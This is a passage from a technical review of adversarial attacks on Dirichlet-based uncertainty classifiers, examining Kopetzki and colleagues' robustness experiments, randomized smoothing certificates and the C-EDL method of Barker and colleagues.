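Kopetzki and colleagues ran a much broader test in October 2020. They compared a Posterior Network, a Prior Network, a Dirichlet network distilled from an ensemble of five, and an evidential network. All four used the same basic architecture on each dataset, with VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar test inputs | Outliers for the Prior Network |
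|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | Japanese characters | clothing |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs in ten classes | house numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
| Sensorless Drive | 49 measurements of a motor | two held-out classes | a third held-out class |
| Segment | 18 measurements of an image region | regions of sky | regions of window |

The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with perturbation limits from 0.1 to 4.0 on inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. The limits make sense as L2 distances, because an L-infinity limit of 1 would already allow any input. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and a limit of 4.0 lets an attacker change every colour value by about 7% of its range. On Segment, which has only 18 measurements per input, a limit of 4.0 would let an attacker change each one by 94% of its range, so the attacked input need not resemble the original. Results at large limits on the two tabular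 datasets are therefore weak evidence about small, deceptive changes.

Two of the models differ from the versions their inventors recommended. The loss listed for the evidential network is the expected squared error without the penalty on wrong evidence. The Prior Network's loss is the forward KL divergence, with a target parameter of only 10 for the correct class. Before any attack, its differential entropy separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 62.4. Using mutual information, Malinin and Gales had reported 97.8 for a forward-KL network trained with the same outliers, so this Prior Network was a poor representative of the method.

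### Accuracy and the ranking of errors

Label attacks defeated most of the networks on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 1.0, PGD reduced the evidential network's accuracy from 89.8% to 2.7%, while FGSM reduced it to 18.1%. The gap between the two attacks was wider on MNIST. At a limit of 4.0, the evidential network classified 74.4% of digits correctly under FGSM but 40.9% under PGD, and the Posterior Network classified 79.2% correctly under FGSM but 13.0% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both networks.

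Even PGD may have missed adversarial inputs. On Segment at a limit of 0.2, it reduced the Prior Network's accuracy to 47.6%, whereas the weaker FGSM reduced it to 40.5%. Such a result usually means that PGD's step size or number of steps was poorly chosen. Kopetzki and colleagues did not try gradient-free attacks, which could have shown whether the gradients were misleading. The Prior Network's 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.5 needs this check, since the other three networks fell to between 11.5% and 20.5%.

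The table shows how well uncertainty still separates correct predictions from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack. It reports AUPR, with strength S as the measure of certainty and correct predictions as the positives. Accuracy is listed beside each score because it is the AUPR expected by chance.

| Model | No attack: accuracy / AUPR | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
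| Posterior Network | 89.5 / 98.7 | 51.7 / 56.2 | 13.2 / 7.8 | 2.2 / 1.2 |
| Prior Network | 88.2 / 92.9 | 68.4 / 60.5 | 54.0 / 37.6 | 37.9 / 24.9 |
| Distilled ensemble | 86.1 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 78.3 | 20.5 / 18.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Evidential network | 89.8 / 97.9 | 48.8 / 57.2 | 11.5 / 10.2 | 2.7 / 4.0 |

AUPR ranged from 92.9 to 98.7 without an attack and from 0.8 to 24.9 at a limit of 1.0. Much of this drop reflects the loss of accuracy, but the networks also got worse at ranking their predictions by certainty. At 0.2, three of the four still ranked predictions better than chance, and the distilled ensemble was clearly the best. At 0.5, all four scored below chance, so they tended to be more certain of their wrong predictions than of their right ones.

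PGD's objective may explain this reversal. The attack keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the prediction has changed, which can build up strong evidence for a wrong class. Images that are still classified correctly after the attack have lost evidence, and many probably end up close to a class boundary. A threshold on S would then accept misclassified images before correctly classified ones.

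The FGSM results also bear on the 2018 claim. Using differential entropy, the evidential network had an AUPR of 76.8 and an accuracy of 74.4% on MNIST at a limit of 4.0, and an AUPR of 19.9 and an accuracy of 18.1% on CIFAR-10 at 1.0. Uncertainty therefore separated right from wrong predictions only slightly better than chance, even under the weak attack. This could still fit the high entropy that Sensoy and colleagues observed if FGSM raises uncertainty on right and wrong predictions alike. The FGSM test isn't a direct replication, because the loss, network and uncertainty measure were different.

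### Detecting an attack

To test attack detection, Kopetzki and colleagues mixed attacked images with their originals and treated the attacked ones as the positive class. Random guessing scores 50%. The worst possible ranking, in which every attacked image is less uncertain than every original, scores about 30.7% (1 − ln 2).

| Model | FGSM, limit 1.0 | PGD, limit 1.0 | FGSM, limit 4.0 | PGD, limit 4.0 |
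|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 63.1 | 32.9 | 73.8 | 31.2 |
| Prior Network | 70.1 | 49.2 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Distilled ensemble | 68.7 | 38.7 | 76.5 | 31.4 |
| Evidential network | 62.9 | 46.3 | 72.5 | 42.5 |

These are AUPR scores for differential entropy on CIFAR-10. Uncertainty was moderately useful for detecting FGSM attacks. Under PGD at a limit of 4.0, all four networks tended to be more certain about attacked images than clean ones, and the Posterior Network came close to the worst possible score. An adaptive attack was unnecessary because PGD produced convincing examples of wrong classes, which made the networks more certain even though PGD was not designed to keep uncertainty low.

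Kopetzki and colleagues report exactly the same CIFAR-10 figures for differential entropy and for strength, for every network and every limit. The two measures rarely rank inputs identically, so one set was probably copied by mistake. This leaves a small doubt about which measure the PGD columns show, but the conclusion would be the same for either.

For the Posterior Network, mutual information scored 80.7 at a limit of 4.0, while strength scored only 31.2, although the two measures should rank inputs almost identically when S is large. On MNIST, strength scored higher, with 92.6 against 36.7 for mutual information at a limit of 0.5. Rounding errors at very large strengths may explain these disagreements, and they would have to be ruled out before treating the 80.7 as successful detection.

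Detection worked better on MNIST. The Prior Network scored 97.1 at a limit of 0.5, but it classified 97.4% of the attacked digits correctly, so most of its warnings concerned inputs it had classified correctly. At 2.0, the distilled ensemble scored 96.0 while getting only 48.8% of the digits right. A user could have detected this attack from the ensemble's uncertainty, but the uncertainty was little help in deciding which predictions to trust, because its AUPR for separating right from wrong predictions was 50.2, close to chance.

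The Sensorless Drive measurements also produced an exception. The Posterior Network's detection score fell from 47.7 at a limit of 0.1 to 36.9 at 0.5, then rose to 85.0 at 2.0 and 99.0 at 4.0. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that its density model explains the good scores at large limits. A change of 4.0 can shift each of the 49 measurements by 57% of its range, which may carry the input far from all the training examples. But an attacker would have no reason to go that far, because at 0.5 the network's accuracy was already down to 4.0% and its uncertainty was not a useful warning.

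### Attacking the uncertainty

For their uncertainty attacks, which ignore the predicted class, Kopetzki and colleagues used PGD with differential entropy as the objective, in two versions:

- **Attack on familiar inputs:** raise the entropy of a CIFAR-10 photograph until the classifier treats it as unfamiliar.
- **Attack on unfamiliar inputs:** lower the entropy of a house number until the classifier treats it as one of the known classes.

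The first version could shut down a system that sends uncertain inputs to people, because those people would have to handle nearly every input. The second could make a system act on inputs it was never trained to handle. The earlier three-class detector, for example, accepts any vacuity up to 0.2. Changing a familiar image's Dirichlet parameters from (28, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 1) raises its vacuity from 0.1 to 0.25, so the detector rejects it although the predicted class is unchanged. Changing an unfamiliar image's parameters from (1, 1, 1) to (13, 1, 1) lowers its vacuity from 1 to 0.2, so the detector accepts it.

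The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers when the attack alters one group and leaves the other alone.

| Model | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | House numbers attacked, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 87.0 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 20.2 | 54.3 | 33.5 | 30.3 |
| Prior Network | 62.4 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 3.6 | 35.6 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
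| Distilled ensemble | 87.0 | 63.6 | 29.3 | 6.1 | 66.1 | 26.2 | 5.1 |
| Evidential network | 88.0 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 15.5 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 |

At the usual limit of 0.5, every network did worse than chance at ranking the two groups, whichever group the attack altered. Attacks at half that limit could remove most of the separation. The evidential network did best when the attack altered house numbers, but its AUROC at 0.5 was 47.9, below the 50 expected from guessing.

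Kopetzki and colleagues' main results use AUPR instead. With the photographs under attack at a limit of 1.0, AUPR fell from between 54.4 and 82.8 to between 15.6 and 17.9, close to the worst possible score. The lowest scores are all 15.4, which is the minimum when positives make up about 28% of the test inputs, so guessing would score about 28 rather than 50.

MNIST was again much easier to defend. At a limit of 1.0, attacks on the digits reduced the AUROC for separating them from Japanese characters from 99.8 to 97.1 for the Prior Network and from 99.2 to 92.1 for the distilled ensemble. At 4.0, the scores fell to 8.7 and 1.2, respectively. The Prior Network looked safest on digits but was the weakest on photographs.

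The Posterior Network produced another apparent exception on Sensorless Drive. When the attack tried to make unfamiliar measurements look familiar, AUROC fell from 85.3 to 27.3 at a limit of 0.5, then rose to 99.5 at 4.0. The model can't be more robust at the larger limit, because every change within 0.5 is also within 4.0, so the attacker could have reused the changes that worked at 0.5. The attack's search must have failed at 4.0, perhaps because large steps carried the inputs into regions where the density was almost zero and the gradients gave no useful direction. The lowest score in the row, 27.3, is therefore the safest estimate of the model's robustness.

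### Training on attacked and noisy inputs

Kopetzki and colleagues tried to harden the same four families by adding one of three kinds of altered input to the training set:

1. inputs from PGD attacks on the cross-entropy loss, which aim at the class
2. inputs from PGD attacks on differential entropy, which aim at the uncertainty
3. inputs with random noise

Training against label attacks had little effect on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 0.5, the evidential network's accuracy under PGD rose from 11.5% to 14.6%, the distilled ensemble's from 20.5% to 23.6% and the Prior Network's from 54.0% to 55.8%. The Posterior Network's fell slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. The training also did not reliably improve detection of label attacks. Training against uncertainty attacks gave similar accuracies.

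Gains this small are better evidence about the training procedure than about Dirichlet outputs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a strong attack, although that attack was under an L-infinity limit, so the results are not directly comparable. If adding attacked inputs to the training data barely makes a network's predicted classes more robust, there is little reason to expect it to make the uncertainty estimates more robust. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a stronger procedure would work, such as one that builds the attack into the Dirichlet loss.

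On MNIST at a limit of 4.0, training against label attacks raised the Prior Network's accuracy from 4.8% to 79.5% but left the distilled ensemble at 0.2%. The Prior Network's gain is suspect because the training may have masked its gradients rather than made it more robust.

### Certificates based on random noise

The result of an attack depends on how well it searches, so Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomized smoothing, which can prove that no change within a certain distance alters a decision. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the ordinary classifier on each copy, and outputs the most frequent answer. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes the method as the only certified defence that scaled to ImageNet at the time.

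The proof relies on the fact that when an attacker changes an image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image largely overlap with those of the original. The share of copies that get each answer can therefore change only by a limited amount, so an answer with a large majority keeps it if the change to the image is small enough.

Uncertainty is a number, while the method needs a choice between fixed answers. Kopetzki and colleagues chose a threshold for each network, using validation data, so that the network labelled inputs below it "familiar" and those above it "unfamiliar" as accurately as possible. With only two answers, the certified radius is

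R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority answer's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and 99% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, R is 0.23. No change with an L2 size below 0.23 can then make the smoothed detector label the image unfamiliar. If only 75% fall below it, R shrinks to 0.07.

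The estimate of p comes from a finite number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. The largest certified radii in the results are 0.38, 0.76 and 1.91 for σ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, or about 3.8σ. This is roughly the most the formula allows when 100,000 copies all give the same answer. With a σ of 0.1, the certified radius therefore can't reach the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, even if the detector gives the same answer on every copy.

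A certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, which needs many passes through the network, and not to the single pass that makes Dirichlet classifiers attractive. It also does not guarantee that the decision is right. With σ = 0.1 and no robust training, the Posterior Network certified 23.6% of the CIFAR-10 images as familiar and wrongly certified 74.9% as unfamiliar. Kopetzki and colleagues consider certified mistakes worse than adversarial inputs, because the wrong answer applies to an unaltered image and to everything near it.

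### Why one kind of input gained at the other's expense

The next table shows how each kind of training affected the certificates at σ = 0.1. Each cell gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images certified as familiar, then the percentage of house-number images certified as unfamiliar. Higher is better for both.

| Model | No robust training | Label attacks | Uncertainty attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
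| Posterior Network | 23.6 / 99.3 | 22.2 / 99.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 | 63.3 / 93.4 |
| Prior Network | 83.2 / 3.7 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 99.2 | 1.5 / 97.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7 / 27.9 | 49.0 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 81.5 | 68.6 / 86.3 |
| Evidential network | 53.2 / 54.9 | 29.4 / 96.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 |

A detector that gave every input the same answer would score 100 on one group and 0 on the other, with the largest possible certified radius. Its average score would be only 50, so the failure is easier to see when the two scores are averaged. After training against label attacks, the Prior Network scored 99.8 on photographs and 0.0 on house numbers. The 99.8 came from giving almost everything the same label, not from getting better at recognising familiar images.

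More noise made the problem worse. Without robust training, at σ = 0.5, the Prior Network certified all the photographs as familiar and none of the house numbers as unfamiliar, while the Posterior Network certified none of the photographs and all of the house numbers. The certified radii were large, averaging 1.47 and 1.37, but neither network could tell the two groups apart.

A misplaced threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose clean photographs have a vacuity of about 0.1 and clean house numbers about 0.4, and the threshold is 0.25. If noise adds 0.3 to both, the photographs move to 0.4 and the house numbers to 0.7. The house numbers still have higher vacuity, but both groups are now above the threshold, so the smoothed detector labels all of them unfamiliar. In a network where noise lowers vacuity, both groups could end up below the threshold. Resetting the threshold using noisy images,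 to 0.55 in the first case, would separate the groups again.

This could happen in the experiment if Kopetzki and colleagues chose their thresholds on images without noise. It would also explain why training with random noise worked best, since the networks learned to handle the noise that smoothing adds. At σ = 0.1, the average of the two certified percentages rose from 61 to 78 for the Posterior Network, from 46 to 77 for the distilled ensemble and from 54 to 76 for the evidential network. Only the Prior Network stayed near 50. Training against either kind of attack never raised the average above 63.

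Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that robust training helps with either familiar or unfamiliar inputs, but rarely both, which is fair for the networks trained on attacks but too harsh on noise training. Noise training improved results on both kinds of input for the distilled ensemble and the evidential network, while the Posterior Network lost only six points on house numbers and gained 40 on photographs. The certificates were small, though, with average radii between 0.16 and 0.27 for these three networks.

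The noise level also mattered on MNIST. At σ = 0.1 and without robust training, between 90.6% and 97.0% of digits were certified as familiar, and between 77.3% and 98.7% of Japanese characters were certified as unfamiliar. At σ = 0.5, at most 17.3% of digits were certified as familiar, because the noise made nearly all of them look unfamiliar.

Certificates for the predicted class were weaker on CIFAR-10. Without robust training, 31.7% to 42.8% of images had a certificate for the correct class at σ = 0.1. Training against label attacks raised the Prior Network from 42.8% to 56.2% and the distilled ensemble from 31.7% to 41.7%, but hardly changed the other two. At σ = 0.5, all the networks were within a few points of the 10% that a constant guess would achieve. A familiar photograph could therefore be certified against rejection without having a certificate for its class.

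### Certifying the uncertainty score directly

In the 2021 conference version of the study, Kopetzki and colleagues use a different smoothing method, based on median smoothing, and report that it significantly increases robustness. They describe the effect of adversarial training as minor. Median smoothing outputs the median uncertainty over many noisy copies of an input instead of a majority vote. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* mentions earlier work that used the median this way to certify networks that predict numbers.

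The certificate guarantees that if an attacker changes the input by at most ε, the median uncertainty of the altered input will lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the scores for the original's noisy copies. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If vacuity is 0.15 at the 16th percentile and 0.30 at the 84th, no change of size σ can move the median vacuity outside that range, so the input will stay accepted at a threshold of 0.35.

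This removes the need to choose a threshold before computing the certificate and allows a worst-case AUROC that compares the upper limits for familiar inputs with the lower limits for unfamiliar ones. However, the certificate would not improve a poor ranking. If the network gives every noisy copy of a house number low uncertainty, the certificate guarantees that the uncertainty stays low. Median smoothing also needs many passes, and with ε at twice σ the range already runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, which may be too wide to be useful.

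Neither a vote on familiarity nor a median score certifies what a system that can reject inputs needs most, namely that no small change leads it to accept a wrong class. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, bring rejection and smoothing together. A simple version of the idea is to add "reject" to the list of possible answers. Suppose that 70% of the noisy copies of a photograph give "frog", 25% give "reject" and 5% give "deer". The certified radius for two competing answers is half of σ times the difference between their values of Φ⁻¹:

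- "Frog" stays ahead of "reject" for changes up to 0.60σ.
- "Frog" stays ahead of "deer" for changes up to 1.08σ.

With σ = 0.25, the smoothed system is guaranteed to answer "frog" for changes up to 0.15, and either "frog" or "reject" for changes up to 0.27. Between these distances, an attacker may be able to make the system reject the frog image but can't make it answer "deer". Whether the extra distance is useful depends on how many rejected inputs the operator can tolerate.

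## Comparing predictions across altered copies of an input

Like randomized smoothing, Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning (C-EDL) makes several predictions for each input. It makes them from a handful of altered copies and lowers the evidence when the predictions disagree. A slight rotation doesn't change what a picture shows, so if it changes the network's evidence a great deal, that evidence was probably unreliable. *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) presents C-EDL as an addition to an already trained evidential classifier, so no retraining is needed.

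The method first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*. The conference version has a new title but reports the same main results, with relative reductions of up to about 55% in the share of OOD inputs accepted and 90% in the share of adversarial inputs accepted. The conference slides by Barker and colleagues give figures for one pair of datasets, which match the preprint's, and add AUROC scores. The figures below for the other five pairs come from the preprint.

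### Measuring conflict and reducing the evidence

C-EDL makes T altered copies of an input and runs each through the network to get a separate Dirichlet. The experiments used T = 5 and altered the copies with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to two pixels and slight random noise. Two quantities measure the conflict.

The first, V, is the variation between copies. For each class, it divides the standard deviation of αₖ over the copies by the mean, and then averages over the K classes:

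V = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ / μₖ

The second, R, is the rivalry between classes within each copy:

R = average over copies of [1 − exp(−β Σ rₖⱼ²)], where rₖⱼ = 2 · min(αₖ, αⱼ)² / (S · max(αₖ, αⱼ))

The sum runs over all pairs of classes, and rₖⱼ is large when two classes have similar parameters that make up much of the strength S. The conflict score combines the two quantities:

C = V + R − VR − λ(V − R)²

C-EDL then averages the Dirichlet parameters over the copies and shrinks them all by the same factor:

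new αₖ = (average αₖ) · exp(−δC)

Barker and colleagues set β to 1.5, λ to 0.5 and δ to 1. With λ at 0.5, the terms containing both V and R cancel, leaving C = (V − V²/2) + (R − R²/2). Variation and rivalry can each add at most 0.5 to the score, so C-EDL never shrinks the parameters below 37% of their average.

Suppose a classifier chooses among three classes for each of two copies of an input. In one case it favours the first class for both copies, and in the other it favours a different class for each.

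| | Copies agree | Copies conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameters | (28, 1, 1) and (28, 1, 1) | (28, 1, 1) and (1, 28, 1) |
| Variation V | 0 | 0.621 |
| Rivalry R | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Conflict score C | 0.007 | 0.435 |
| Shrinking factor | 0.993 | 0.647 |
| Average parameters | (28, 1, 1) | (14.5, 14.5, 1) |
| Parameters after shrinking | (27.8, 0.99, 0.99) | (9.4, 9.4, 0.65) |
| Vacuity | 0.101 | 0.154 |

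In the conflicting case, the first two classes each have parameters of 28 and 1, with a mean of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 13.5. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.931 for each of these classes and zero for the third, so the average across the three is 0.621.

Even this complete contradiction raises vacuity only from 0.1 to 0.154, so a detector with a vacuity threshold of 0.2 would still accept the input. Differential entropy rises more, from −4.80 to −3.27, but averaging alone raises it to −3.41. How much the shrinking step can contribute therefore depends on the uncertainty measure.

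C-EDL shrinks the parameters αₖ rather than the evidence αₖ − 1, so the parameters can fall below one. If both copies give the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1), R is 0.865 even though the copies agree, and each parameter shrinks to 0.61. Vacuity is then 1.63 and the belief masses are negative. The result can still be used to rank inputs, but vacuity can no longer be read as a share of an opinion.

Barker and colleagues' proof that C increases with conflict assumes that V can't exceed 1, but with five copies V can reach almost 2. If each of five copies yields 99 units of evidence for a different one of five classes, V is 1.90, C is only 0.09 and the strength falls by 9%. With ten classes, the same pattern gives a V of 0.95, and the strength falls by about 40%. The flaw therefore matters mainly for problems with few classes.

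### What the experiments found

Barker and colleagues trained small networks, similar to LeNet, on three sets of familiar images and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured coverage, the percentage of inputs the classifier accepts, which should be high for familiar images and low for the rest. The main experiments used the PGD attack, with an L2 limit of 1.0 for the networks trained on MNIST and 0.1 for the others.

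Each cell in the next table shows the results for the original evidential classifier (EDL), the average over five altered copies without any shrinking, and the full C-EDL.

| Familiar images → unfamiliar images | Familiar images accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → clothing | 96.6 / 94.9 / 94.2 | 2.5 / 2.0 / 2.0 | 52.2 / 16.4 / 15.5 |
| MNIST → Japanese characters | 95.4 / 93.7 / 92.4 | 3.2 / 2.2 / 1.9 | 20.9 / 4.2 / 3.0 |
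| MNIST → handwritten letters | 92.7 / 90.7 / 89.9 | 10.7 / 8.9 / 8.9 | 7.8 / 1.5 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 67.3 / 60.5 / 54.7 | 10.9 / 6.6 / 4.7 | 20.0 / 2.4 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 63.3 / 59.5 / 53.2 | 17.2 / 13.3 / 9.6 | 14.0 / 5.5 / 3.2 |
| Flowers → weeds | 63.7 / 51.7 / 47.5 | 8.9 / 5.6 / 1.8 | 13.6 / 6.9 / 1.9 |

C-EDL accepted fewer unfamiliar and attacked images than EDL on every pair. Averaging the copies accounted for more than 90% of the reduction for attacked images on the first four pairs, 79% on CIFAR-100 and 57% on weeds. The conflict score contributed more to the reduction on photographs than on digits, but it also raised the share of familiar photographs that the classifier rejected by four to six percentage points.

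Barker and colleagues describe the loss of familiar images as marginal. This is reasonable for MNIST, where coverage fell by about three points, but not for the photographs, where it fell by 10 to 16 points.

They also report that accuracy on familiar images stayed at 99.96% for MNIST paired with clothing and rose from 95.9% to 98.0% for CIFAR-10 paired with house numbers. These must be accuracies on accepted images only, because such small networks could not classify 96% of all CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Multiplying accuracy by coverage shows that EDL accepted and correctly classified 65% of the photographs, and C-EDL 54%.

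The seven comparison methods included I-EDL, Relaxed-EDL, the Posterior Network and median smoothing over 50 noisy copies. C-EDL accepted the fewest attacked images on most pairs, but some of the alternatives kept many more familiar ones:

- On CIFAR-10 with house numbers, median smoothing accepted 3.3% of attacked images and 65.6% of familiar ones, compared with C-EDL's 1.3% and 54.7%. However, it accepted 10.4% of unaltered house numbers.
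- On flowers with weeds, Relaxed-EDL accepted 1.3% of attacked images and 64.8% of familiar ones, compared with C-EDL's 1.9% and 47.5%. It also needed only one pass through the network.

Barker and colleagues tried Monte Carlo dropout as another way to get several predictions for one input. It usually did worse than altering the image. With house numbers, C-EDL accepted 9.4% of attacked images using dropout and 1.3% using altered copies.

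Each copy needs its own pass through the network, so five copies require about five times the computation, although the paper calls the extra computing time negligible. A graphics processor with spare capacity can run the copies together, which may keep the delay short. An ensemble of five networks requires a similar amount of computation to make a prediction, but the extra networks must also be trained and stored.

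### What kind of attack the results cover

The attacked images were evidently the unfamiliar ones. Barker and colleagues illustrate the attack on a picture of clothing, and the acceptance rates also suggest this. When changes were limited to 0.1, the digit classifier accepted only 1.2% of attacked images, compared with 96.6% of ordinary digits. A change that small could not have made almost every digit look unfamiliar.

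The results therefore concern attempts to get an image of a coat classified as a digit. They do not show whether C-EDL would reject a 3 that an attacker had altered to be classified as an 8. "Adversarial input" usually means an input of this second kind, and the 2018 claim was about such inputs.

PGD was also poorly suited to getting these images accepted. It raised the classification loss, but an image of a coat has no correct digit class, so raising that loss is only an indirect way to gain acceptance. On three of the six pairs, C-EDL accepted fewer attacked images than unaltered ones. With house numbers, it accepted 1.3% after the attack and 4.7% before it, so an attacker would have done better with the unaltered images. If we use the higher figure for each classifier, C-EDL reduced acceptance from 20.0% to 4.7%, a fall of 77% instead of 94%. For handwritten letters, the same comparison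 gives a fall of only 17%, from 10.7% to 8.9%.

Barker and colleagues varied the type and size of attack on the classifier trained on MNIST, using images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Each cell gives the percentage that EDL accepted, followed by the percentage that C-EDL accepted.

| Alteration | Size 0.1 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.2 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.3 | 52.2 / 15.5 |
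| FGSM | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.1 | 4.4 / 0.7 |
| Random black and white pixels | 1.7 / 1.5 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

Under PGD, C-EDL's figure rose from 0.3% to 15.5% when the limit doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, with no sign of levelling off. The FGSM result at 1.0 is weak evidence of robustness. A change of that size to every pixel could turn the coat into a real digit, so FGSM's low acceptance rate shows only that it searched poorly. The random pixels aren't an attack in the same sense, since they make most images look less like digits. The main experiments on photographs used a limit of 0.1, a fifth of the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10.

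The attacks also didn't account for the altered copies or the conflict score. An attacker who knew about the check could average the gradient over many random rotations and shifts to find a change that works on nearly all of them. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on the dropout detector used the same idea.

If an attack produces (1, 28, 1) on every copy, C is 0.007, just as it is when all the copies favour the right class. The attacker doesn't need to defeat the conflict score separately, because getting the same wrong answer on every altered copy produces little conflict. The main unanswered question about C-EDL's security is how much larger the attacker's change to the input would have to be to achieve this.

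### Whether the alterations and the threshold can be trusted

A rotation of 15 degrees or a shift of two pixels rarely changes the class of a digit or an everyday object. It could change the class where orientation or position matters, as on a dial. A table of measurements may have no obvious alteration that is certain to preserve the class.

The alterations must preserve the class for a person, and the network must also give similar evidence for the altered copies of a familiar image. The lost coverage on photographs suggests that these networks often did not. Training with the same rotations and shifts might help, but it would remove the advantage of not retraining. It could also make the evidence for unfamiliar images more stable and so reduce the conflict that C-EDL relies on.

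Barker and colleagues chose the threshold using held-out familiar and unfamiliar images, to maximise the share of familiar images accepted minus the share of unfamiliar ones accepted. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't do this. The choice of unfamiliar images also affects how many familiar ones are accepted. C-EDL accepted 94.2% of MNIST digits when the threshold came from a comparison with clothing, but 89.9% when it came from a comparison with letters. Barker and colleagues did not test a threshold chosen with one set of unfamiliar images on another set.

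The AUROC scores in the conference slides suggest that the threshold had a large effect on the headline result. For separating digits from attacked clothing, AUROC rose only from 96.6 with EDL to 98.3 with C-EDL, while coverage fell from 52.2% to 15.5%. If the AUROC and coverage figures describe the same networks, then in at least 97% of pairs of an accepted attacked image and an accepted digit, EDL was less certain about the attacked image. Many of the attacked images must then have been only just above the threshold, and a stricter threshold would have rejected them. A fairer comparison would set each method's threshold to accept the same share of familiar images.

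### Would an ordinary softmax classifier gain as much?

Barker and colleagues mention test-time augmentation, which averages an ordinary classifier's predictions over altered copies of an input, but object that it doesn't explicitly separate the two types of uncertainty. This is a reason to prefer a Dirichlet output for some purposes, but it doesn't show that a Dirichlet output detects attacks better. The experiments don't show this either, because none of the seven comparison methods was an ordinary softmax classifier.

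A softmax classifier would probably gain much of the same benefit, because averaging was responsible for most of C-EDL's effect on attacked images and doesn't require Dirichlet outputs. In the example with conflicting copies, the corresponding softmax outputs would be (0.93, 0.03, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.93, 0.03). Averaging them raises the predictive entropy from 0.29 to 0.82, exactly as averaging the Dirichlet parameters does. The difference of 0.53 is the mutual information between the label and the choice of copy, which measures disagreement without any concentration parameters.

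A Dirichlet output adds information about the strength of the evidence, but averaging the parameters lets a single copy with a lot of evidence dominate. Suppose an attack works on one of five copies, which gives (1, 28, 1), while the other four give (2, 1, 1). The average is (1.8, 6.4, 1), so the classifier picks the wrong class although four copies favoured the right one. Averaging the softmax probabilities would narrowly pick the right class. C-EDL would probably still reject the input, because it shrinks the parameters, which raises vacuity from 0.33 to 0.67.

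A direct test would compare a softmax network and an evidential network of the same design, using the same altered copies of each input and accepting the same share of familiar images. Until someone runs this test, the results can't be credited to the Dirichlet output.

### When to use altered copies instead of retraining

C-EDL suits someone who already has an evidential classifier, can't retrain it and mainly wants to reject unfamiliar inputs. It also requires alterations that preserve the class and enough computing time to run the classifier several times per input. Averaging the outputs across copies without the conflict score is a sensible first step, particularly for photographs, where the score further reduces coverage of familiar images.

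Retraining is better when the system has to give the right class under attack. Shrinking all the parameters by the same factor can't correct a wrong prediction, and rejecting an altered stop sign may not be good enough for a vehicle that has to act on it. Adversarial training is the best-established way to retrain for this purpose, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the version that Kopetzki and colleagues tried on Dirichlet classifiers barely helped on CIFAR-10. Retraining is also safer if attackers are likely to know about the altered copies, provided that the retrained network has withstood an adaptive attack.
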